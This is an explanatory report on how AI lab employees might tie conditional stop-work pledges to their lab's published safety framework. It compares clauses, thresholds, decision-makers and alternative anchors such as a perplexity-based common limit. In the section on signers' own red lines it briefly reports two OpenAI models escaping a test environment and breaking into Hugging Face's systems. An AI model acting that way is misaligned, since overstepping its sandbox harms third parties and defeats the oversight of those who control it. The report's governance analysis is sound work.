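# Tying AI lab employees' pledges to the lab's own published safety framework

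## Employee pledges and lab safety frameworks

A conditional pledge is a promise to take a stated action if a stated condition is met. In AI, employees of frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, would make the promise, usually to stop work. One engineer who refuses to work on a model that seems dangerous sacrifices a lot and changes little, since colleagues finish the job. If a pledge takes effect only once enough colleagues have signed, nobody has to be the first to refuse.

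Every conditional pledge needs a trigger, the condition that obliges the signers to act. The labs' published safety frameworks look like a good source for one. In a safety framework, a lab sets out which dangerous capabilities it watches for in its models and what it will do when a model has them. Employees could promise to stop work if their employer goes back on that policy. The framework would then be the pledge's anchor, the outside text a reader has to consult to learn what the trigger means.

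As of December 2026, no group of lab employees appears to have published a pledge tied to their lab's safety framework. The nearest thing is "Pacing the Frontier", a petition that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed by the end of July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signers urge Washington to back an international arrangement for slowing AI development, but they don't make promises about their own conduct, as they would in a pledge. The only model for drafting such a pledge therefore appears to be a proposal with a different kind of trigger.

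### The pledge proposal of May 2026

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted in May 2026 on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI safety, proposes a conditional pledge. Each signer would promise to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier lab signed the same statement. The post leaves both numbers open and provisionally lists seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

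A signer could walk away by taking a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, by walking out against company policy, or by coming to work but refusing to do anything except safety work. Nobody would have to resign, though the author accepts that signers might lose their jobs, and that those on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Signers would give their real names to a secure website and prove where they work. The site's operators would keep the names confidential until the condition is met, and meanwhile post a running total for each lab with the lab's name disguised. The author had not worked out how to verify that someone works at a lab without the employer finding out. The first step would be a survey to learn whether lab employees would sign any version of the pledge, and the author offered the idea for someone else to take up.

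The pledge in this proposal takes effect when at least N employees at every lab have signed, regardless of what the labs do. Signers would have to stop work even if every safeguard were in place, but could keep working after a disaster if a single lab were one signature short. The author seems to have seen that other designs were possible, and asked readers whether the condition should be "of a different shape". To tie the pledge to a lab's conduct, a drafter would have to add a second condition, making the promise roughly: if at least N of my colleagues have signed, and if my employer does X, I will stop capabilities work for K months.

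The head count leaves little to argue about once the site has verified the signatures, because counting them takes no judgement. X is a description of something a company does, and people can argue for a long time about whether a description fits, especially when their salaries depend on the answer. This is why it is attractive to base X on a safety framework that the employer has already written, published and promised to follow.

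### What a safety framework contains

The core of a safety framework is a set of if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the developer needs more time to prepare the mitigations, it delays releasing the model or developing it further.

The primer's worked example is a model that could act as an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, guiding a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may offer such a model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get this advice. It must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so well that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because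 anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse. A developer that cannot do this should not release the model or even store it, which in practice probably means pausing development once there are signs that a model is close to having this ability.

A drafter has to be able to find five things in such a document:

- the capability threshold, which is the level of dangerous ability at which stated safeguards fall due;
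- the evaluations, the tests by which the lab looks for that ability;
- the safeguards themselves, such as security for the weights, filters against misuse or monitoring of the model;
- the person or body that decides whether a model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough;
- the amendment clause, under which the lab can change any of this.

Evaluations cannot always settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. In the weapons example, the decisive experiment would be to have novices build and release a weapon with the model's help, which nobody can do. Developers mostly test the model on easier tasks instead, such as answering questions about biology. A model that does badly on these very probably lacks the dangerous ability, but one that does well may or may not have it. These tests can therefore rule a threshold out while models are weak, but after that somebody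 has to make a judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic described itself as close to that point. It had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023. The practice spread after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks, as the UK government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each company committed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, according to the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all"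 if it could not keep risks below its thresholds. The companies called these commitments voluntary and reserved the right to change their approach if they publicly explained why.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, found in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had a framework by December 2025. Eight of the frameworks included conditions for halting development, and all twelve had an amendment clause. Alibaba and DeepSeek, both on the LessWrong author's list, were not among the twelve, so a pledge across all seven labs would have had no framework to refer to at two of them. The frameworks are also no longer purely voluntary, because California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

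Three frameworks matter most for a pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, lists for each threshold what the company plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of threshold, High and Critical. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the document in August 2026. Google DeepMind organises its Frontier Safety Framework around Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

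### A sample trigger and the four terms the lab defines

An employee's first draft of a pledge might well use the trigger *the lab trains past its stated threshold without its stated safeguards*. This trigger is short and sounds like a plain matter of fact, but the lab defines all four terms it depends on: the threshold, the finding that a model has reached it, the safeguards, and the finding that the safeguards suffice.

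Each lab writes its own thresholds, and at the Seoul summit the companies agreed to take input from trusted outsiders, including their home governments, only "as appropriate". A lab can also rewrite a threshold as it gets close to reaching it. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in July 2026, saying it wanted the threshold to track the danger more closely. Four months later, it announced that it had reached the threshold.

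The lab again determines whether a model has reached the threshold, but labs do sometimes find that one has. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so, and that stronger safeguards were therefore due. An employee whose pledge used the sample trigger would at least have known that day that the first half of the condition was met.

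Anthropic's case is more complicated. In a document of 9 November 2026 about its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold for automated AI research, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its share sale, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company expects its research to go. This is a problem for the sample trigger, because the words "trains past" presuppose a trained model that has passed the threshold, and Anthropic had declared the threshold met without naming any such model.

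An outside body may also date the event differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared five days before the filing. METR, which had seen extensive non-public data, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Employees who rely on the lab's finding and those who rely on METR's opinion could therefore disagree by months about when the duty to act began. However, METR thought the crossing only plausible, which is weak grounds for resigning.

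A pledge that refers only to "stated safeguards" could mean either Anthropic's own plans or its recommendations for the industry, which its current framework lists separately. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". With OpenAI, the issue is more about when safeguards apply. In the version of the Preparedness Framework that METR quotes, a model at the High level needs security controls during development but other safeguards only before release, while a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development as well. OpenAI could therefore train a model past High before putting any misuse filters in place and still comply with its framework.

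The last term, the finding that the safeguards suffice, may be the hardest for a signer to check, since a filter can exist and still be easy to bypass. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on what the company may then develop or release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must also approve when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors pose anyway. Outside reviewers, where Anthropic uses them, publish their opinions but have no veto.

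Suppose a lab trains a model that many of its engineers believe is over the threshold, but the responsible officers find that it is not. The sample trigger can be read in two ways here. If "past its stated threshold" means past it in fact, each signer has to judge, and some will judge differently from others. The phrase could also mean past it according to the lab, in which case the employer decides when its own employees are obliged to stop work. Unless the drafter chooses one reading, people will have to fight over the meaning when such a case arises.

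### Breach triggers and weakening triggers

The sample uses a breach trigger, so signers must act when the lab passes its stated threshold without its stated safeguards. The alternative is a weakening trigger, which obliges them to act when the lab loosens the framework's requirements.

The second kind of trigger covers cases where the lab weakens its framework instead of breaching it. For example, a framework might require the lab to be able to protect a model's weights from foreign intelligence services before training the model beyond a certain level. If the lab's security team is a year behind schedule, the lab could train the model anyway and commit a breach. It could also publish a new version that requires protection only against ordinary criminals, then train the same model in full compliance. If the pledge refers to whichever version is in force, the breach trigger applies only in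 the first case.

A breach and a weakening of the framework also differ in who can see the evidence. Evidence of a breach, such as test results and the state of the security work, is mostly inside the company. Some signers would have access to it, but most of the public would not. Anthropic commits to sharing its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and to letting staff report suspected noncompliance anonymously. Anyone can spot a weakening by comparing the old and new versions of the framework. Anthropic publishes each new version, with a record of the changes, on or before the day it takes effect. This is useful to signers, but they may get no warning if the new version is published the same day it takes effect.

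Some weakenings are clear from the text, as when Anthropic in May 2025 widened the class of insiders its security standard did not have to protect against. Others are debatable, such as the threshold Anthropic revised in July 2026, which may describe the same danger better or may set a higher bar before safeguards are required. If a pledge were triggered by a weakening of the framework, its signers would have to decide which.

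## Whether to borrow the lab's own words

Instead of using the lab's framework, the signers could write their own red line, cite a legal duty, or use a standard that several labs share. Each option avoids some of the problems with terms the lab defines, but each has drawbacks of its own.

### The case for borrowing

The main reason to use the lab's own words is that employees can sign a pledge without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. They disagree about this a great deal, even when they sign the same text. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects statements from people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", while another OpenAI signatory, who posts as viemccoy, wrote "I'm not in favor of stopping". These two would probably struggle to write a red line together. They might still both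 promise to stop work if OpenAI breaks its own framework, since a person can think a safety rule too strict or too lax and still expect the company to follow it.

The petition's drafters got people with such different views to sign by keeping the wording vague. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, or say how bad the risks might be. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, complained that "emerging risks" could mean models that sometimes break out of their test environments, or machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but thought it was the right choice. A petition can be vague, but people who sign a pledge need to know when to stop work. A lab's framework gives them more precise wording that they don't have to negotiate among themselves.

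Management also has trouble calling a line extreme when management wrote it. Executives have to argue instead that they did not cross it, and they may well have a case. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that when critics said in February 2026 that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards its framework required, the company replied that the wording was "ambiguous". Employees are still better off arguing about whether the lab crossed its own line than about whether their fears are reasonable, because colleagues and journalists can read the text and judge for themselves.

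Borrowing the lab's wording is also more practical. Organisers who write their own red line have to agree on it with hundreds of colleagues, perhaps without the employer finding out. The framework is already public, and some of the people they want to recruit carry it out in their jobs. An OpenAI engineer probably knows roughly what the Critical threshold is, and may already have an opinion on whether the company takes it seriously.

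Finally, the lab tests its models under its framework and writes reports on the results. If signers choose their own threshold, there may be nobody measuring whether the lab has crossed it. Signers may still see only part of the lab's evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company gave METR a high level of access and let it publish its main conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A drafter would therefore do better to tie the trigger to a published conclusion than to the data behind it. Outside access may improve, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI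 development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to place independent evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

A pledge could also make the evidence less reliable. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force a very costly slowdown. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. But if the same finding would also lead several hundred colleagues to stop work, the people who run the tests would face even more pressure, and some of them might have signed the pledge themselves.

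### The case against

The lab wrote its safety framework, judges whether it has broken it, and can change it. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that such policies on their own "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient" (quoted by Gallagher). They reasoned that the investors and computing providers behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns, so even a company that started out caring about safety would come under pressure to maximise profit to keep the resources it needs to stay at the frontier.

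In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Hermle and Leicht seem to have been right about that commitment, for roughly the reason they gave.

However, their claim was about policies "on their own", and a pledge is meant to add pressure from employees. Labs need researchers as well as investors. If dropping a commitment meant losing a large share of the research staff for several months, executives would have to weigh that loss against what they would gain.

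There seems to be little evidence that employees would enforce a framework in this way. In the remarks that Gallagher quotes, Karnofsky and Kaplan explain Anthropic's change by commercial pressure and don't mention staff. The July petition is the best evidence that lab employees will act together on safety in public. Mowshowitz reproduces one count, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed within a day, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The share among senior researchers was probably higher. But OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it, so signing carried little risk for most of these people and is weak evidence of how many would stop work against their employer's wishes.

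A second problem is that a lab can follow its framework and still do what a signer most fears. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it would stop testing models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. An employee who worries mainly about AI propaganda swinging elections would get little from a pledge tied to that document. Such a pledge may also do little about the worry behind the July petition, that AI research will speed up until nobody can understand or control the results. With a trigger built on thresholds and safeguards, a lab could go as fast as it liked, provided it judged its safeguards adequate at each threshold.

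The problem is worse when a pledge covers several labs, because "its stated threshold" means something different at each. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. At Anthropic, two executives make the equivalent decision by judging a whole body of evidence. The same pledge might therefore require xAI's employees to stop work because of a test score, while Anthropic's employees would have to wait for the executives' decision.

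Borrowing the trigger from each lab's own framework would also be unfair to the more careful labs. Employees of the lab that had promised most would tend to stop first while its rivals carried on, and the pledge wouldn't affect a lab with no framework. In the LessWrong proposal of May 2026, signers at every lab would stop together, so no lab would gain much on the others.

A lab that expects employees to use its promises against it may also promise less. There is already a hint of this in Anthropic's response to California's Senate Bill 53, which makes a published framework legally binding. Anthropic published a separate, thinner document for this purpose instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy. By Gallagher's account, this Frontier Compliance Framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Gallagher thinks the company was trying to minimize its legal commitments.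 Lawyers may just write cautiously whenever someone can enforce the result, but then they would presumably do the same once a pledge attached consequences to breaking the voluntary policy.

### How the other anchors compare

| Anchor | Who writes it | Who decides whether the lab has crossed it | Can the lab change it alone? | Same meaning at every lab? | Ready in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
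| The lab's framework | The lab | The lab, unless the pledge names someone else | Yes | No | Yes |
| A red line of the signers' own | The signers | The signers, or a referee they choose | No | Yes, if all sign the same text | Once they agree on the wording |
| A duty in law | Legislators or regulators | A regulator or court | No | In principle, but current state laws point back to each lab's framework | In part |
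| A shared yardstick | Several labs together | Not settled | No, if the others must consent | Yes, if the labs measure it in the same way | No |

**The signers can write their own red line.** They can name exactly what they fear, and the lab cannot edit it. For example, OpenAI's employees could have promised to stop work if one of the company's models broke into another company's systems. In July 2026, two of its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and gone to law enforcement before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Nobody would have needed OpenAI's opinion to know that the break-in had happened. If the signers had borrowed their trigger from OpenAI's framework, they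 would have had to ask whether the models had reached the Critical threshold. Several outside experts thought they might have, but at the end of July OpenAI had not confirmed it.

The example is a little too convenient, because it assumes someone thought of that red line beforehand. Signers have to guess which disasters are coming, and the lab can do something equally dangerous that isn't on their list. They also have to set the line high enough that colleagues would give up pay over it, but low enough that stopping would still help. In July, many of OpenAI's employees might have decided that an accident during a test, after which the company restricted the model, was not what they had meant.

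**A duty in law.** If the line is in a statute, employees don't have to defend it as reasonable, and someone other than the lab decides whether the lab has crossed it. But California's law and New York's similar RAISE Act currently refer back to the frameworks and let the companies decide what goes in them. At Anthropic, a pledge that referred to the legal duty would therefore depend on the thinner of the company's two documents. State law may not be stable either, since the White House recommended in March 2026 that federal legislation override state AI laws.

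The US government has its own thresholds for the models it covers, but employees cannot check a pledge's trigger against them. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the thresholds were not public and that an order issued in June lets the government classify the tests it uses to decide which models count. The director of the National Security Agency makes that decision.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed principles for legislation that include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building their successors. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses these principles. If Congress passed such a limit and regulators published how they measured it, the limit would probably be a better anchor for employees' pledges than any lab's framework, because it would apply to every American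 lab and no lab could rewrite it.

The July petition is evidence that many lab employees want a standard shared by several labs, and that none existed yet. Its signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Several labs have now signed the same text, but if they police themselves, employees who tie a pledge to it would face the same problem of who decides as they do with a single lab's framework.

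On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the most concrete candidate for a yardstick. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggested comparing labs' models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, meaning the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

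Pachocki suggested that labs adopt "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The example given of a milestone was a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. If labs adopted such a limit, a pledge could have a short trigger: *the lab trains a model past the common limit before reaching the milestone*. A numerical limit would leave much less room for dispute than a phrase like "substantial chance of a catastrophic weapon".

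The simplest of several difficulties with this is that labs cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one lab cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, the first model has a loss of 0.7 per token and the second 0.5. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to a naive limit. OpenAI employees replied that this was not hard to adjust for, and that they weren't making a specific proposal. The labs could, for instance, divide the total loss by the number of characters.

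A harder problem to fix is that perplexity describes a model only after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. Labs then train it further to reason, write code and carry out tasks. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity in OpenAI's own figures, although they came out almost three years apart and nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training. A pledge tied to perplexity alone could have gone without being triggered for most of that period. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, added that a lab could easily make its score look worse while barely harming the abilities it cares about.

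Nobody knows which level of loss is dangerous, either. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity (another name for loss) of about 0.68 to 0.7, but did not know what they would be. A framework, by contrast, describes the danger but leaves people to argue over whether a model has reached it.

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, thought this was a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh a judgment of an opening proposal, but the labs have not yet agreed on a numerical limit.

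Anthropic answered on 4 December, when Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that using it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that loss does not measure. Two leading labs have now published comparable kinds of data and said they want a common measure. That is more than existed in the summer, but nobody has set a limit yet, so employees can't promise to stop work at one.

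### When borrowing is the better choice

Borrowing the lab's words works best for a pledge inside one lab, or for a set of pledges that each have a trigger written for that lab's framework. It suits employees who disagree too much about the risks to settle on a red line but mostly agree that the company should do what it said it would.

The framework also has to contain at least one requirement that most signers would stop work over, worded specifically enough for them to recognise a breach without waiting for management to admit it. If the only usable clauses concern paperwork, signers will not give up months of pay for them. The drafter also has to deal with the lab's power to edit the framework.

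Signers who share a particular fear that the framework leaves out should write their own limit for it. They can add it to the same pledge as a second trigger, but they would lose the signatures of colleagues who don't share the fear. They could also write the pledge so that it switches to a common limit if the labs ever adopt one, which would let them start with the framework now without being stuck with it.

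## Clauses in today's frameworks that can serve as a trigger

Each of the three main frameworks is about 20 pages long, and most of the sentences could never trigger a pledge. The labs mix promises with explanations, hopes and descriptions of what they already do, often within one paragraph. Drafters have to read closely to find a clause that colleagues would stop work over, because the most important words may be in a footnote or several pages away from the promise.

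### How to read and grade a clause

The drafter can put six questions to each clause:

1. Whom does it bind? Usually this is the lab, but labs also write about what "a frontier developer" or the whole field should do.
2. At which capability threshold does it apply?
3. What safeguard does the lab owe at that point, and does it have to be working or only planned?
4. When is the safeguard due: during training, before the lab's own staff use the model, or before release?
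5. Who decides whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguard is good enough?
6. Is there an escape clause, which lets the lab lower or skip the safeguard in stated circumstances?

The drafter can use the answers to give the clause one of four grades. A *firm duty* is something the lab must do regardless of what anyone else does. A *conditional duty* is something the lab must do only if some further fact holds, usually about competitors. In a *statement of intent*, the lab writes what it expects, aims for or recommends. A *duty to publish* requires the lab to report something but lets it carry on whatever the report contains.

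One way to test a clause is to imagine how the lab would break it. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached the Critical level. In September 2026 it declared its model Astra Critical, apparently without having published an update. The expectation was wrong, but OpenAI broke no promise because it had only stated its intent, so the sentence can't serve as a trigger.

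A clause's verb is a good first clue to its grade, though it can mislead. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company "will strive to avoid" lowering its safety goals just because it can't meet them, which obliges it only to try. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), releases "take place only after" an internal body has accepted the risk. The word "only" makes this a rule, even though the present tense makes it read like a description.

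### Versions in force in December 2026

The drafter should check whether the lab has replaced its framework before grading anything. As of early December 2026, the newest versions appear to be OpenAI's version 2 of 15 April 2025, Anthropic's version 3.4 of 8 July 2026 and Google DeepMind's version 3.1 of 17 April 2026.

OpenAI's framework is the most likely to change soon. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting it in August because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said on 28 September that the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI has also published posts about its safeguards, including *Managing frontier AI risk* in November, but these posts don't amend the framework, and version 2 still seems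 to be in force.

### OpenAI

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical level when it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

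OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. The same duties apply to a model rated High in cybersecurity, but OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment (harm that the model causes on its own) before large-scale internal use.

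A model reaches the High level for self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The only specific safeguard OpenAI lists at this level is security controls, although a general rule requires it to minimize the associated risk before release. A trigger set there would do little for an employee who worries mainly about runaway AI research.

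The safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI doesn't say how sure it must be that they do. An appendix gives examples of safeguards, which the company warns are not a definitive checklist. Zach Stein-Perlman, reviewing version 2 in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concluded from the missing level of assurance that the document "isn't much of a commitment". A pledge trigger tied to the High safeguards would therefore nearly always end in an argument about whether they were good enough.

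OpenAI's rule for a model at the Critical level is to "halt further development" until the company has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". This is the plainest stopping rule in the three frameworks. It applies while the model is in development, so signers wouldn't have to wait for a release, and it doesn't require a finding about competitors.

The word "specified" weakens the halt, because OpenAI can end it by writing down what a Critical standard requires, before building any of it. Another clause partly covers this gap by requiring a model at Critical to have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risks during development. But people can argue about whether safeguards are sufficient, while the halt depends on whether a specification exists. OpenAI also put the halt in a table column headed "guidelines", and a manager who wanted to argue that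 it was never a strict rule would probably cite that heading first.

The halt may also work only once in each category. After OpenAI has specified a Critical standard for cybersecurity, the next model to reach Critical in cybersecurity would not trigger another halt. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, the company significantly strengthened its protections for the release of Astra. OpenAI could therefore argue that it now has such a standard.

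The halt for self-improvement is probably more useful to a drafter. A model is Critical in this category if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it causes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement like the one from its model o1 to its model o3 in about four weeks. Employees could roughly estimate the speedup from the pace of their own work, without seeing confidential test results.

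**Who decides.** The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the test results and advises on whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI sets scores in advance that indicate a model may have reached one, but they aren't decisive, because the group also uses "holistic judgment". The group then assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, with oversight from a board committee.

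Because the group only advises and leadership decides, a pledge could also be triggered when leadership releases a model after the group finds that its safeguards don't sufficiently minimize the risk. Such a release would follow OpenAI's procedure, which allows leadership to reject the advice, but many employees might be willing to stop work over it. It would also be much easier to establish that this had happened than to establish whether the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. Signers could therefore agree in advance that one of them will request the summary whenever OpenAI announces a model at High or Critical.

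**The marginal-risk clause.** Section 4.3 of the framework is an escape clause for the case where another developer releases a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's reasoning is that such a release raises the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does, so its own safeguards then achieve less. If it can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

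- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this.

Fortune (2025) took this to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. That seems right about release. It is less clear whether the clause could also shorten the halt on development, because the clause mentions only the level of safeguards. OpenAI could argue that if it needs a lower level, it can specify the standard sooner.

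The second condition is useful to signers because OpenAI cannot use section 4.3 without telling the public. But competitors can also affect the decision when the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards suffice, because it factors in the baseline risk from other companies' models. That part of the framework does not require an announcement.

Section 4.3 makes all of OpenAI's safeguard duties conditional. A drafter can remove the condition from the pledge by adding "whatever other developers have done" to the trigger. The pledge would then be stricter than the framework, and OpenAI could fairly reply that it never promised that. Some employees would refuse to sign for the same reason, so the drafter should ask them first.

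OpenAI's new framework may include a better clause. In its September post, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". If the framework requires this, signers could simply check whether the documentation existed before the run continued. They would still have to decide what to do about poor documentation.

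### Anthropic

Anthropic's policy contains many duties to publish but very few to stop. It appears to contain one firm safeguard duty. The company writes that it will "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. These existing safeguards include filters against misuse, access controls, and security for the model's weights. The company adds that the specifics may change but that it will keep measures at least as robust.

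A footnote weakens this by describing the whole column of company plans as a summary of commitments made elsewhere, which readers should not take as "any separate or additional plans". The drafter therefore has to look for the commitment in the rest of the policy or its accompanying documents. The nearest rule in the policy is that Anthropic will keep its practices in line with those described in its latest Risk Report, or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". The company could therefore drop a safeguard and still comply by reporting that it had. It also says it should make a strong attempt to avoid lasting changes that significantly increase the risk, but this again only obliges it to try.

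**Risk Reports.** Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers the company's released models, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. If Anthropic determines between reports that it is using such an internal model, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Each report sets out how the models could cause a catastrophe, the evidence about their abilities, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. Anthropic must also discuss whether it has crossed the thresholds in its recommendations for the industry and, where relevant, whether it meets the safeguards it recommends there.

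Anthropic could write in a Risk Report that it had crossed a threshold, had not met its own recommended standard and was going ahead because competitors would do so regardless. This would comply with the policy if the company explained its reasoning, covered the required points about competitors and got the necessary approvals.

Still, such an admission would be a useful trigger for a pledge, because it would have a date, come from the company, and be available for every signer to read. The trigger might be worded: *Anthropic reports that it has crossed a threshold without meeting the safeguards it recommends for the industry, and continues to develop more capable models.* But signers would be holding Anthropic to a standard that it published and believes in but never accepted as a duty, so they could no longer argue that they were only asking the company to keep its word.

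Anthropic's **Frontier Safety Roadmap**, a separate document, sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company calls these "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress" rather than hard commitments, and it can change them. The Roadmap is therefore a statement of intent with a duty to publish. Signers could learn from a missed goal that the security work is behind schedule. But it would be odd to make a missed goal a trigger, because if employees stopped work whenever the company missed an ambitious target, the company would learn to set easy ones.

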